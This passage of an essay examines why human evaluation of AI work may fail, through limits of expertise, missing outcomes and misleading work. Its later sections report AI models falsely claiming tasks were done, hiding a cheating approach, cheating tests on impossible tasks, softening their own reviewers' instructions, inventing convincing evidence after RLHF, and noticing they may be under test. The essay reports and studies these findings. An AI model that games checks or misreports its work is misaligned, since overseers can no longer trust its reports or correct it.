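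Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians already accept proofs that no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages written over decades. He doesn't think it is necessarily a fault if an AI's proof takes a whole community to interpret.

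The two sides are partly talking about different things. The declaration concerns correct proofs that nobody has digested, so it provides little evidence about how often evaluators catch invalid ones. It bears more on other judgements, such as whether a result is new, whether it matters, and whether it means what was claimed when it was announced. Making these judgements requires understanding the work. Nguyen's reply shows that a group can have this understanding collectively, but its members must between them be able to follow every part.

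Under experimental rules for 2027, STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work, although authors and reviewers may both use AI. The programme committee introduced the requirement because AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, as it wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Peer review assumes that the author has already checked the paper. The video gives reviewers only weak evidence of whether that happened, since an author can learn to explain the main idea of a proof without checking the details.

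The committee was also worried about volume. It limited each author to five submissions, but the public list in November still held 1,665, about twice as many as at each of the two previous conferences.

Some mathematics that is very hard to find remains easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. An example is

$$F(x, y) = (x + y^2,\; y)$$

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point, and for this map it equals 1 everywhere. The map has an inverse made of polynomials, $(x - y^2,\; y)$. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has such an inverse. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved this in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely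 quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

A reader can check a counterexample of this kind by calculating the determinant, seeing that it is constant, and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, so no inverse can exist. An undergraduate could do this with a computer algebra program without knowing how the model found the map. People can check the result without being able to match it, as they can with a chess program's win. The forecast applies where people can judge a result only through a long argument that they can't follow.

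### A hundred papers a day

Research is also short of reviewing time, which may be the real problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira sorted their agents' output into 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes. One person spending three working days on each would need more than seven months to review what the agents had produced in weeks. Gusev and Bernal Neira consider three days too few to check a full paper carefully.

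In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the number theorist Kontorovich (2025) takes this further. He imagines an AI that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are correct and one contains an error. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the error, and checking frontier mathematics may not be much easier than producing it. He would spend his days confirming correct work and might still miss the one subtle mistake. Kong and colleagues mention a system called FARS that has already produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

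In Kontorovich's example, time runs out before expertise does. Suppose 30 specialists are available, each paper takes one of them three days to review, and a specialist who reads a flawed paper finds the flaw 30% of the time, roughly the rate at which medical reviewers found planted errors. The specialists can then read 10 of each day's 100 papers, so they catch 3% of the flawed ones. Perfect skill would raise this to 10%, while ten times as many specialists would raise it to 30%, so extra time would help more than extra skill.

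However, the 300 specialists would still let through 70% of the flawed papers. Kontorovich wants to build new theorems on old ones, and for that he can tolerate almost no undetected errors. Once someone had read every paper, reviewers could catch more errors only by spending longer on each paper or by knowing more. There may not even be 300 such specialists, if only a few dozen people in the world can follow that kind of argument.

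A slower version of the thought experiment removes volume as a factor. Suppose the AI writes one paper a year and ten specialists have the whole year to read it. If expertise is the limit, they could still be unable to judge it. The closest historical case is the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Human mathematicians produced the proof using computers. Its referees worked on it for years and could not certify it, and a machine check settled the matter in 2014. The case shows that years of expert attention are sometimes not enough, though the main obstacle may have been the proof's size rather than any idea the referees could not grasp.

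Expert attention can also fail unnoticed. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory that appeared in 2010 and came into wide use. Nobody found the gap in its proof for thirteen years.

### Where specialists would fail first

If this view is right, human evaluation should fail first on long, original arguments in mathematics and theoretical science, where few people can follow the work and it has no short certificate like the Jacobian counterexample. It should fail somewhat later in experimental science, where another laboratory can repeat a result without understanding the theory behind it, and later still on most code, which a competent engineer can understand and run. Strategic advice is hard to place in this order, because an executive can usually follow every step of a plan and still not know whether it will work.

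Specialists should be able to evaluate routine research for longer than work at the frontier. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a project that used AI to screen 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders assessed 200 of them and judged 63 correct, but only 13 meaningful. They could evidently follow the work, and their main difficulty was that so much of it was wrong or already known.

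A planted-error test on proofs could measure $h$ more directly than the medical trials did. Researchers would give specialists a day, a week or a month with the same set of flawed proofs. If the catch rate kept climbing with more time towards the rate the use requires, the view would be wrong for that kind of work. It would be right if the rate levelled off well below that and specialists from a closer field reached a higher plateau. Gusev and Bernal Neira found few measurements of error detection in published proofs, so there is little to compare the results with, even for proofs written by people.

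Evaluators could also use real mistakes to tell a lack of time from a lack of expertise. When an error turns up in an AI-written paper that had passed review, the editors could show the reviewers the faulty step without telling them what was wrong with it. A reviewer who sees the problem within minutes probably needed more time on that page, while one who still can't see it needed more expertise. If lack of time explained nearly all the missed errors in frontier mathematics, the shortage of expertise that Hubinger expects would still be some way off.

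## The view that missing outcomes are the first limit

People who expect missing outcomes to be the first limit think that evidence of whether work was good arrives too late, or never, for much strategic advice and public policy, and for some research on AI safety. A company, for example, learns whether its five-year strategy was good only after it has spent the money. They think people have never evaluated such work reliably, and that AI will make this weakness harder to ignore.

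The shortage of outcomes also limits how good experts can become. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable only when the field is regular enough to learn and the expert has practised for a long time with feedback. A weather forecaster gets feedback every day, while a chief executive may oversee only three mergers in a career. If strategy has few real experts, having too few outcomes to learn from may be the reason.

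Even someone who does see the results may see too few. Suppose that 50% of plans succeed with an average adviser and 60% with a good one. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of recognising the good adviser, and at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that an average one is different. A textbook formula gives the number of independent results needed:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

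A trading firm that makes 50 independent trades a day would have enough results within four days, while a company that adopts one five-year plan after another would need 970 years.

People have partly got round this by judging the adviser as well as the advice. Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a reader may trust a physics textbook because of the professors' reputation and the peer review behind it. A manager may also have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work. Carlsmith thinks this sort of evidence may be harder to get about an AI, so evaluators would have to rely more on the work itself. This best explains why AI would expose a weakness that people have long lived with.

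### What supplies the check

Carlsmith sorts research by how evaluators judge its quality. In "number-go-up" domains, they use a metric. For example, developers can measure whether a new training method makes a language model better at predicting text from the internet.

In what he calls normal science, evaluators ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or how to interpret its results. They can answer many of these questions by running more experiments. They can also use the formal methods of mathematics and logic, which have worked fairly well even when people checked the work without a computer.

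In conceptual research, evaluators can only judge work by thinking and arguing about it, without seeing the answer. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Whether work counts as conceptual depends on which checks are available, not on how much insight it took. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast of the world economy in 2050 does count, even though people will eventually know whether it was right.

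Carlsmith thinks conceptual research has the weakest record because its disagreements are widespread and rarely go away, while experts in physics and biology have come to agree on a great deal. Sciences where the checks are missing also seem weaker to him, such as neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments.

Disagreement among experts is useful evidence here because it limits how many of them can be right, even when nobody knows the answer. If they split 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, at most 60% are right. Experts who agree can still all be wrong, as physicists were about the aether. Carlsmith concedes that philosophers often agree on which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he raises the possibility that ethics is especially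 hard to evaluate, even compared with other conceptual research.

Work can move from one category to another. A board choosing a business strategy can only think and argue about it, but years later it can measure the profit. Carlsmith points out that such results are slow and scarce, so developers would struggle to train an AI on them. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, has moved too. Researchers could once only speculate about whether an AI would deceive its trainers, but now they run experiments on the question. Carlsmith considers much of today's alignment research about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. He is concerned about the part that nobody can yet test, such as overall strategies for building very capable systems safely.

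### Tasks that are unsafe to try

Some outcomes are missing because obtaining them would be dangerous. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how directly a test measures what matters and how safe it is. A new drug can be tested directly by giving it to a patient, who may die, or safely in a petri dish, where it may behave differently than it would in a person.

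For commercial tasks, developers can usually find intermediate tests. To train an AI to make money, a developer could start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one, and finally let the AI run a company and measure the company's value. Each test is more direct than the one before and more expensive to fail, but an irresponsible company could try even the last test and learn from the result. Griffin thinks a company could judge even a document about its culture by the eventual effect on profits.

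Nobody could test the safety of a superintelligent AI by releasing it and correcting its training after a catastrophe. Griffin also distrusts the safer substitutes, such as rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators. He says the main uncertainty in his argument is how much researchers can learn about far more capable models from experiments on today's. If the lessons carry over, researchers can test alignment methods safely on today's models, and the shortage of outcomes is much less serious.

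### How a safety assessment could go wrong

Bowkis and colleagues consider what this would mean for a developer that uses AI agents to do its safety research. At each stage, people and the current agents study the next, more capable system. They produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not sabotaging the research, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

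A developer can't directly measure whether a system would do serious harm if it had the chance, because giving it the chance would be unsafe. Researchers therefore use proxies. They test whether the system is honest, examine its internal workings, or study "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Even when a study has a clear result, somebody has to judge what it implies about a more capable system in real use. That judgement may be systematically wrong, and no outcome arrives in time to correct it.

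The next step, combining the studies, can fail even if each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they all fail.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose researchers start with a 20% probability that the system is scheming. A system that isn't scheming would pass all ten tests, while a scheming one would pass each test half the time. If the researchers treat the tests as independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to

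$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5^{10}}{0.2 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.8} \approx 0.02\%$$

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. The chance that a scheming system passes all ten is then about 0.101 instead of 0.001, and the probability of scheming after ten passes is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.101}{0.2 \times 0.101 + 0.8} \approx 2.5\%$$

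This is about a hundred times as high. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

To make this correction, researchers have to know what the papers share. A shared technique is easy to spot, but errors that come from the agents' common training data or from biases common to the human reviewers are harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are, so comparing them in pairs would not be enough. Researchers could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but they would then depend on the agent's judgement.

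In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. But an over-optimistic safety assessment leads the developer to deploy the system, so the first clear evidence of the error could be the harm the system causes. Bowkis and colleagues also expect training on human approval to hide errors from reviewers, which would worsen the problem, though the argument about missing outcomes does not depend on it.

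The argument applies mainly to systems more capable than today's. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. Researchers who study these models therefore learn from outcomes, namely failures small enough to survive. The argument succeeds only if the first catastrophic failure comes without smaller ones that would have warned researchers in time. That is plausible if a system becomes capable enough to hide its aims, but it is still a prediction.

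### Agreement among executives

Researchers can at least measure how consistently people judge business advice. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 experts with management experience in Europe, who wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers. The expert who wrote each task also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts then graded six AI models' answers to each task without knowing which model had written each answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reasoning, marked it against the checklist, and ranked the six answers by preference. Grading took more than 4,000 hours.

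An answer solved a task if it scored at least 3 on average and met at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks, and the weakest solved 18.4%. The authors also wrote their own answers for 33 of the tasks, and these reached 92.4%.

Part of this gap comes from the way Arnal and colleagues built the test. The people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, and they had to revise each task, about 30 times on average, until a small AI model could meet no more than 60% of the task's checklist. The grades measure how closely an answer matched an experienced manager's idea of a good one, not what would happen to a company that followed the advice.

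The experts often disagreed. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Between two experts, τ was 0.34 for preferences and 0.43 for rankings based on the checklist. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.34 means that two experts put 67% of pairs of answers in the same order. If there is a right order, one of them is wrong on each of the other 33%, so the average expert gets at least one pair in six wrong, and possibly many more, because experts who agree can both be wrong. A single expert's rankings agreed much better across the three methods, at 0.67 to 0.77, so much of the disagreement between experts came from their different views of what good advice looks like.

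An AI judge agreed with individual experts at 0.47 to 0.51, which was more than the experts agreed with each other, and with their average at 0.54 to 0.55. Arnal and colleagues reject the conclusion that the AI judges advice better than a single expert does, because it exaggerated the differences between strong and weak models and missed much of the variety in human opinion. The experiment could not show which judge was more accurate, because that would have required results from companies that acted on the advice.

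### Advice with measured results

One experiment did measure business results after owners received advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, studied small businesses in Kenya, such as farms, restaurants and internet cafés. According to Columbia Business School, 640 owners took part. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice through WhatsApp. The others received standard business guides. The researchers then surveyed revenues and profits over about two and a half months.

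They found no clear effect on average. The estimate in the February 2024 draft was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%, though the evidence for the gain is weaker than for the loss. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The weaker performers were more likely to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while the stronger ones chose suggestions that fitted their circumstances.

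An owner would have struggled to learn this from their own accounts. Revenues in such businesses vary a lot from month to month, and no owner can see what would have happened without the assistant. The researchers could detect the effects only because they compared hundreds of businesses randomly assigned to groups. This supports the view that decision-makers lack evidence of outcomes even when they know how much money they made.

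The same experiment suggests a way around the shortage of outcomes. A single AI system can advise hundreds of businesses at once, so researchers can gather more results in ten weeks than a human consultant might see in a career. This would work for decisions that thousands of firms make every month, such as pricing and advertising, but not for one-off decisions such as a merger between two particular companies or a country's response to an invasion.

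The result also somewhat supports the view that expertise is the first limit. The better performers seem to have chosen better advice before they saw any results, which suggests that people who know their business can judge some advice in advance. But the better performers may instead have had more money or more loyal customers, which let them make the advice work.

Measuring outcomes was not enough to explain them. In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker performers had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They later dropped this explanation and attributed the result to the choice of advice instead. They also could not tell whether a price cut that lost money in the first two months would have paid off in a year.

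### Do early judgements predict results?

If evaluators could predict results well, it would matter less that outcomes arrive late. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this on research ideas about language models. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated an AI system's ideas higher than those of human experts. Si and colleagues then assigned 43 of the ideas at random to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers graded the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

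| Average score out of 10 | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |

After the projects were carried out, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, so reviewers who read just the proposals could tell little about which projects would turn out well. The AI system was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so the study is better evidence about reviewers than about what AI can do today. The final scores are still opinions, but the reviewers who gave them could see experimental results.

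In this case, evaluators could get the missing evidence by testing the ideas. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work, roughly as long as Arnal and colleagues' experts spent grading answers to 413 tasks. Testing an idea therefore took about ten times as many hours as getting two expert opinions on a business problem. Where experiments are possible, outcomes are missing partly because evaluators lack the time to run them.

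Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, studied business ventures whose results would soon be known. They had AI models and people predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more. The predictions of the people, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees, had rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.45 with the amounts raised. The best AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human.

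These results support the claim that people judge ventures poorly in advance. They are also evidence that this need not remain a problem, because once the fundraising closed, anybody could see which forecaster to trust. Csaszar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which AI ratings of start-ups correlated with those of venture capitalists. That study had no outcomes to check the ratings against, so the agreement could have come from shared biases. But money raised on Kickstarter is only an early sign of success, and a model that predicts it well may be no better at predicting which companies survive for ten years.

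### Sound reasoning and short-run forecasts

Evaluators might not need outcomes if they could judge advice by its reasoning. A careful reader can catch an arithmetic error, an illegal step or a plan that ignores the company's debts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, the company Forum AI interviews experts about how they reason and turns the answers into written standards that people or an AI judge can apply. Experts using the standards scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on a common measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

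Forum AI tested this on news answers, asking whether the answers were neutral and used good sources. A reader can check a source the same day, but can't check the results of a five-year plan that soon. Written standards would probably make judges of strategy more consistent, since Arnal and colleagues' experts also agreed most when they used the checklists. Any gain in accuracy would depend on the standards, which would come from experts who had seen few outcomes.

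Short-run accuracy may also be a poor guide to which advisers to trust about long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) made predictions about threats to humanity. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the long-run risks, so a government could not have used it to decide whether to believe the high or the low estimates.

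This does not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, since nobody yet knows which long-run estimates are right. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate in the short run, so their records gave little reason to prefer either group. Both had trouble predicting AI progress even over three years. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

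Short-run forecasts are more useful when a plan depends on early milestones. If an AI adviser predicts that a new product will have 10,000 customers within six months, the board will find out whether it does before spending most of the budget. The board would learn much less from early sales if the plan's success depended on how a rival responded in the fourth year.

### Which work would be affected first

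On this view, evaluation is already unreliable for one-off decisions in strategy and public policy, and for the conceptual part of safety research. It should stay reliable longer for routine business decisions, because companies can run trials, and longer still for experimental science, where results take months but do arrive. It should stay reliable longest for code and mathematics, because people can run a program and a computer can check a formal proof. The other two forecasts predict nearly the reverse order.

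Evaluation was never reliable, but that does not prove that missing outcomes are the binding limit, because the use may not require a high catch rate. Companies have always chosen strategies without knowing whether they would work, and many accept a high risk of being wrong. Missing outcomes would start to bind if companies let AI make decisions that they can't easily reverse, or if they needed to show that its advice was better than a person's. The limit more clearly binds in the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe, which require a catch rate close to 100%.

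A planted-error test would be of limited use here, because researchers can plant only mistakes they already recognize. They could instead take strategic plans from ten years ago, disguise the companies, and ask evaluators to predict which plans succeeded. One group could get extra time, another could consist of industry experts, and a third could see each company's first-year results. The forecast that missing outcomes bind first would be wrong for this kind of advice if the industry experts predicted success well without those results. If only the first-year results improved predictions much, missing outcomes would be the binding limit.

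AI developers could run a similar check on their safety assessments. Before each release, they could write down which failures they expect and how often, then compare the list with what users and monitoring systems report. If the predictions stayed accurate as models became more capable, developers would have less reason to fear an undetected error in the next assessment. If they kept underestimating minor failures, they would have evidence of overly optimistic assessments before a mistake caused serious harm.

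## The view that evaluators are misled before they are outmatched

Some people expect misleading work to be the first limit on human evaluators, arising while they can still judge most of what AI produces. For example, an engineer who knows how to test a program, has an hour to do it and can see the results at once may still approve a broken program because the AI reports that it works. People who hold this view blame training on human approval, which rewards whatever evaluators accept, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones evaluators overlook.

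In the earlier model of time and expertise, a lack of expertise lowers $h$, the share of errors an evaluator could ever recognise, while misleading work mainly lowers $p$, the rate at which the evaluator finds those errors. A misled evaluator would recognise the error if somebody pointed to it, but has no reason to look there.

### How approval selects errors

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right and is unable to get the other 40 right. Of the wrong answers, 30 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a subtle one. Evaluators approve every correct answer, but they miss 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones. They therefore approve 71 answers and catch 29 of the 40 wrong ones.

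The developer then trains the model on these approvals. On the 40 questions that the model can't answer correctly, a subtly wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and an obviously wrong one only 0.1. In a standard form of RLHF, the ideal result of training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. The ratio of subtle to obvious errors therefore grows by a factor of

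$$e^{(0.8-0.1)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.32$, the factor is about 9, so the ratio changes from 1:3 to 3:1.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Obvious errors | 30 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 30 |
| Answers approved | 71 | 85 |
| Catch rate | 72.5% | 37.5% |

The evaluators are as good at spotting each kind of error as before, and the model never had to intend to deceive them. Halving $\beta$, which lets training change the model more, would raise approval to 91 and lower the catch rate to about 23%.

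The catch rate can also fall when training improves the model. Suppose training had taught the model to correctly answer 20 of the questions it had gotten obviously wrong. The catch rate would still have fallen, to 55%, but the number of uncaught errors would have dropped from 11 to 9. In the table, that number rises from 11 to 25. The forecast therefore depends on errors being easier to hide than to fix. That is most plausible for tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where evaluators have no independent test to run.

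Some errors may escape notice without any such selection, because AI makes mistakes that people rarely make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and puts "scheming" in the name of the test file, which lets the model being tested tell what the test is for. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to check the file name.

### Higher approval without better answers

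*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested this directly in 2024, on small models that are now far out of date. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. The 35 reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and the 10 programming evaluators were students with Python experience. The study used 250 questions for each task and compared the model's outputs before and after RLHF.

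One version of the reading model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups.

| | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
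| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first set-up, evaluators of the trained model did worse than chance, though they had not become careless. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues imitated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the evaluator's tests caught the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the trained model's program,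 which passed only 26.8%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on their tests.

On the reading task, the trained model's arguments were more consistent than the untrained model's, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the trained model had made up. The untrained model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer.

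Wen and colleagues also tried a tool that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their model.

This is good evidence that training on approval can make the same evaluators worse at the same task, but weaker evidence that misleading work is the first limit they meet. Evaluators were wrong on the reading task more than 40% of the time before RLHF, and nobody can read a passage of several thousand words carefully in three minutes. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so lack of time was clearly part of the problem. The programming task is closer to what the forecast describes, but its reward was a stand-in for approval. Wen and colleagues did not test whether evaluators with more time or skill would have been misled less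 by the trained model.

### Research that raised confidence in errors

More time does not always help. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first said how confident they were in each choice. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave a final estimate. Half of them received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

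Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when it was wrong. Those without the suggestions ended up right on 74% of the questions, and those with them on 73%. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all of its answers without doing the research.

An evaluator can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer after finding no evidence against it. Suppose that an AI is right 75% of the time, and that evaluators find contrary evidence for 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. An evaluator should raise their confidence from 75% to 82% if they find no such evidence, and lower it to 43% if they do. Average confidence in the wrong answers should still fall, to about 66%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants either missed contrary evidence or gave it too little weight.

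Their written explanations support this. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another did not understand the legal question well enough to decide, and sided with the AI because it was usually correct. Participants' research still had some value, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

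Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which people helped by a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and unaided people. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. That strategy can outperform both the person and the chatbot even if the person never sees through a false argument, but it stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows. The message counts support this explanation only weakly, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations anyway.

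The study shows that an evaluator who has seen the AI's answer may use extra time to confirm it. It does not show that evaluators go wrong before AI outmatches them, because most of its participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts might be less biased, and that better methods of helping evaluators might work where their suggestions failed.

### Work that looks finished

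Long tasks give an AI more opportunities to mislead, because the evaluator often reads a report on the work instead of the work itself. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that when he used Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on such tasks, they often stopped early and reported that they had finished. Their reports listed everything they had done, sometimes with tick marks, but included little about what they had left out. In his experience, they were most likely to skip difficult parts whose absence was hard to notice.

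In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to set up new computers with an existing script. The script produced errors, but the model told him the job was done. In another, several copies of a model had worked separately on a task that a program could score. He asked the model to combine their approaches, and it did not warn him that one approach had scored highly by cheating. He spent time refining the combination before he found out.

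When he asked directly whether a job was complete or an approach was cheating, the model usually told him immediately. This is perhaps the best evidence for the view that people can be misled before they are outmatched, because he had the expertise to understand the problem and needed only a few seconds to ask about it. It also suggests an easy remedy, at least for problems that a user knows to ask about.

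Greenblatt suspects that developers' grading of hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail. He does not think the models were sabotaging his work. In many of his examples, he could not tell how much of the problem came from a tendency to make work look good and how much came from a lack of ability.

He also used separate copies of the model as reviewers, which helped but had four weaknesses:

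- When a model launched its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that made the review less critical.
- Reports on the work could persuade a reviewer that a failed task had succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.
- Reviewers' ratings were a poor guide to real progress, partly because attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better.
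- Reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for.

Choosing among attempts can therefore favor misleading work even without further training. Greenblatt thought he saw more cheating when he had a model make several attempts and kept the best one. Where the problems were worst, his instructions and extra checks solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another, but he had to design them for the particular task.

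He gave a 70% chance that within a year these behaviours would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using AI, including a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. These forecasts apply to tasks that are as difficult for future models as his own tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result.

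These forecasts rest largely on one researcher's experience with two models, which he often ran for long periods without supervision on unusually hard tasks. He also drew on what other users told him, but he did not measure how often the problems occurred across a fixed set of tasks. He expected people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to see these problems much less often.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

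Developers have measured related behaviour by giving models coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly. Bowkis and colleagues quote two results, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of attempts.

The first figure comes from the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also cheated 45% of the time, so the default rate did not improve over the three versions. However, when instructed not to cheat, Opus 4.7 cheated 12.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

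The second figure appears in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and comes from tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI. The rate had been 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deception by GPT-5.5 on its other tests of whether a model conceals important information. But in 22.1% of samples across its tests, the model wrote that its alignment might be under test, so it could behave differently in ordinary use.

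The two rates are not comparable, because one counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports. Neither measures how often people would be fooled. The researchers knew the tasks were impossible, so they knew any claim of success was false. Ordinary users would not know when a task was impossible, but the model could often complete their tasks honestly.

Some newer models do much better on a closely related test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from the system card that Anthropic published in June. Models had to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and some features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8, 4.6% for Fable 5 and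 6.0% for Mythos 5.

This is a large improvement in behaviour very like what Greenblatt described, and it is evidence against the idea that overselling must get worse as models become more capable. But part of the remaining problem may be harder to count. According to Digital Applied, Mythos 5 was more likely to describe a real bug as a design decision than to report it. Anthropic also saw Opus 4.8 reason about how its outputs would be graded, although this seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly.

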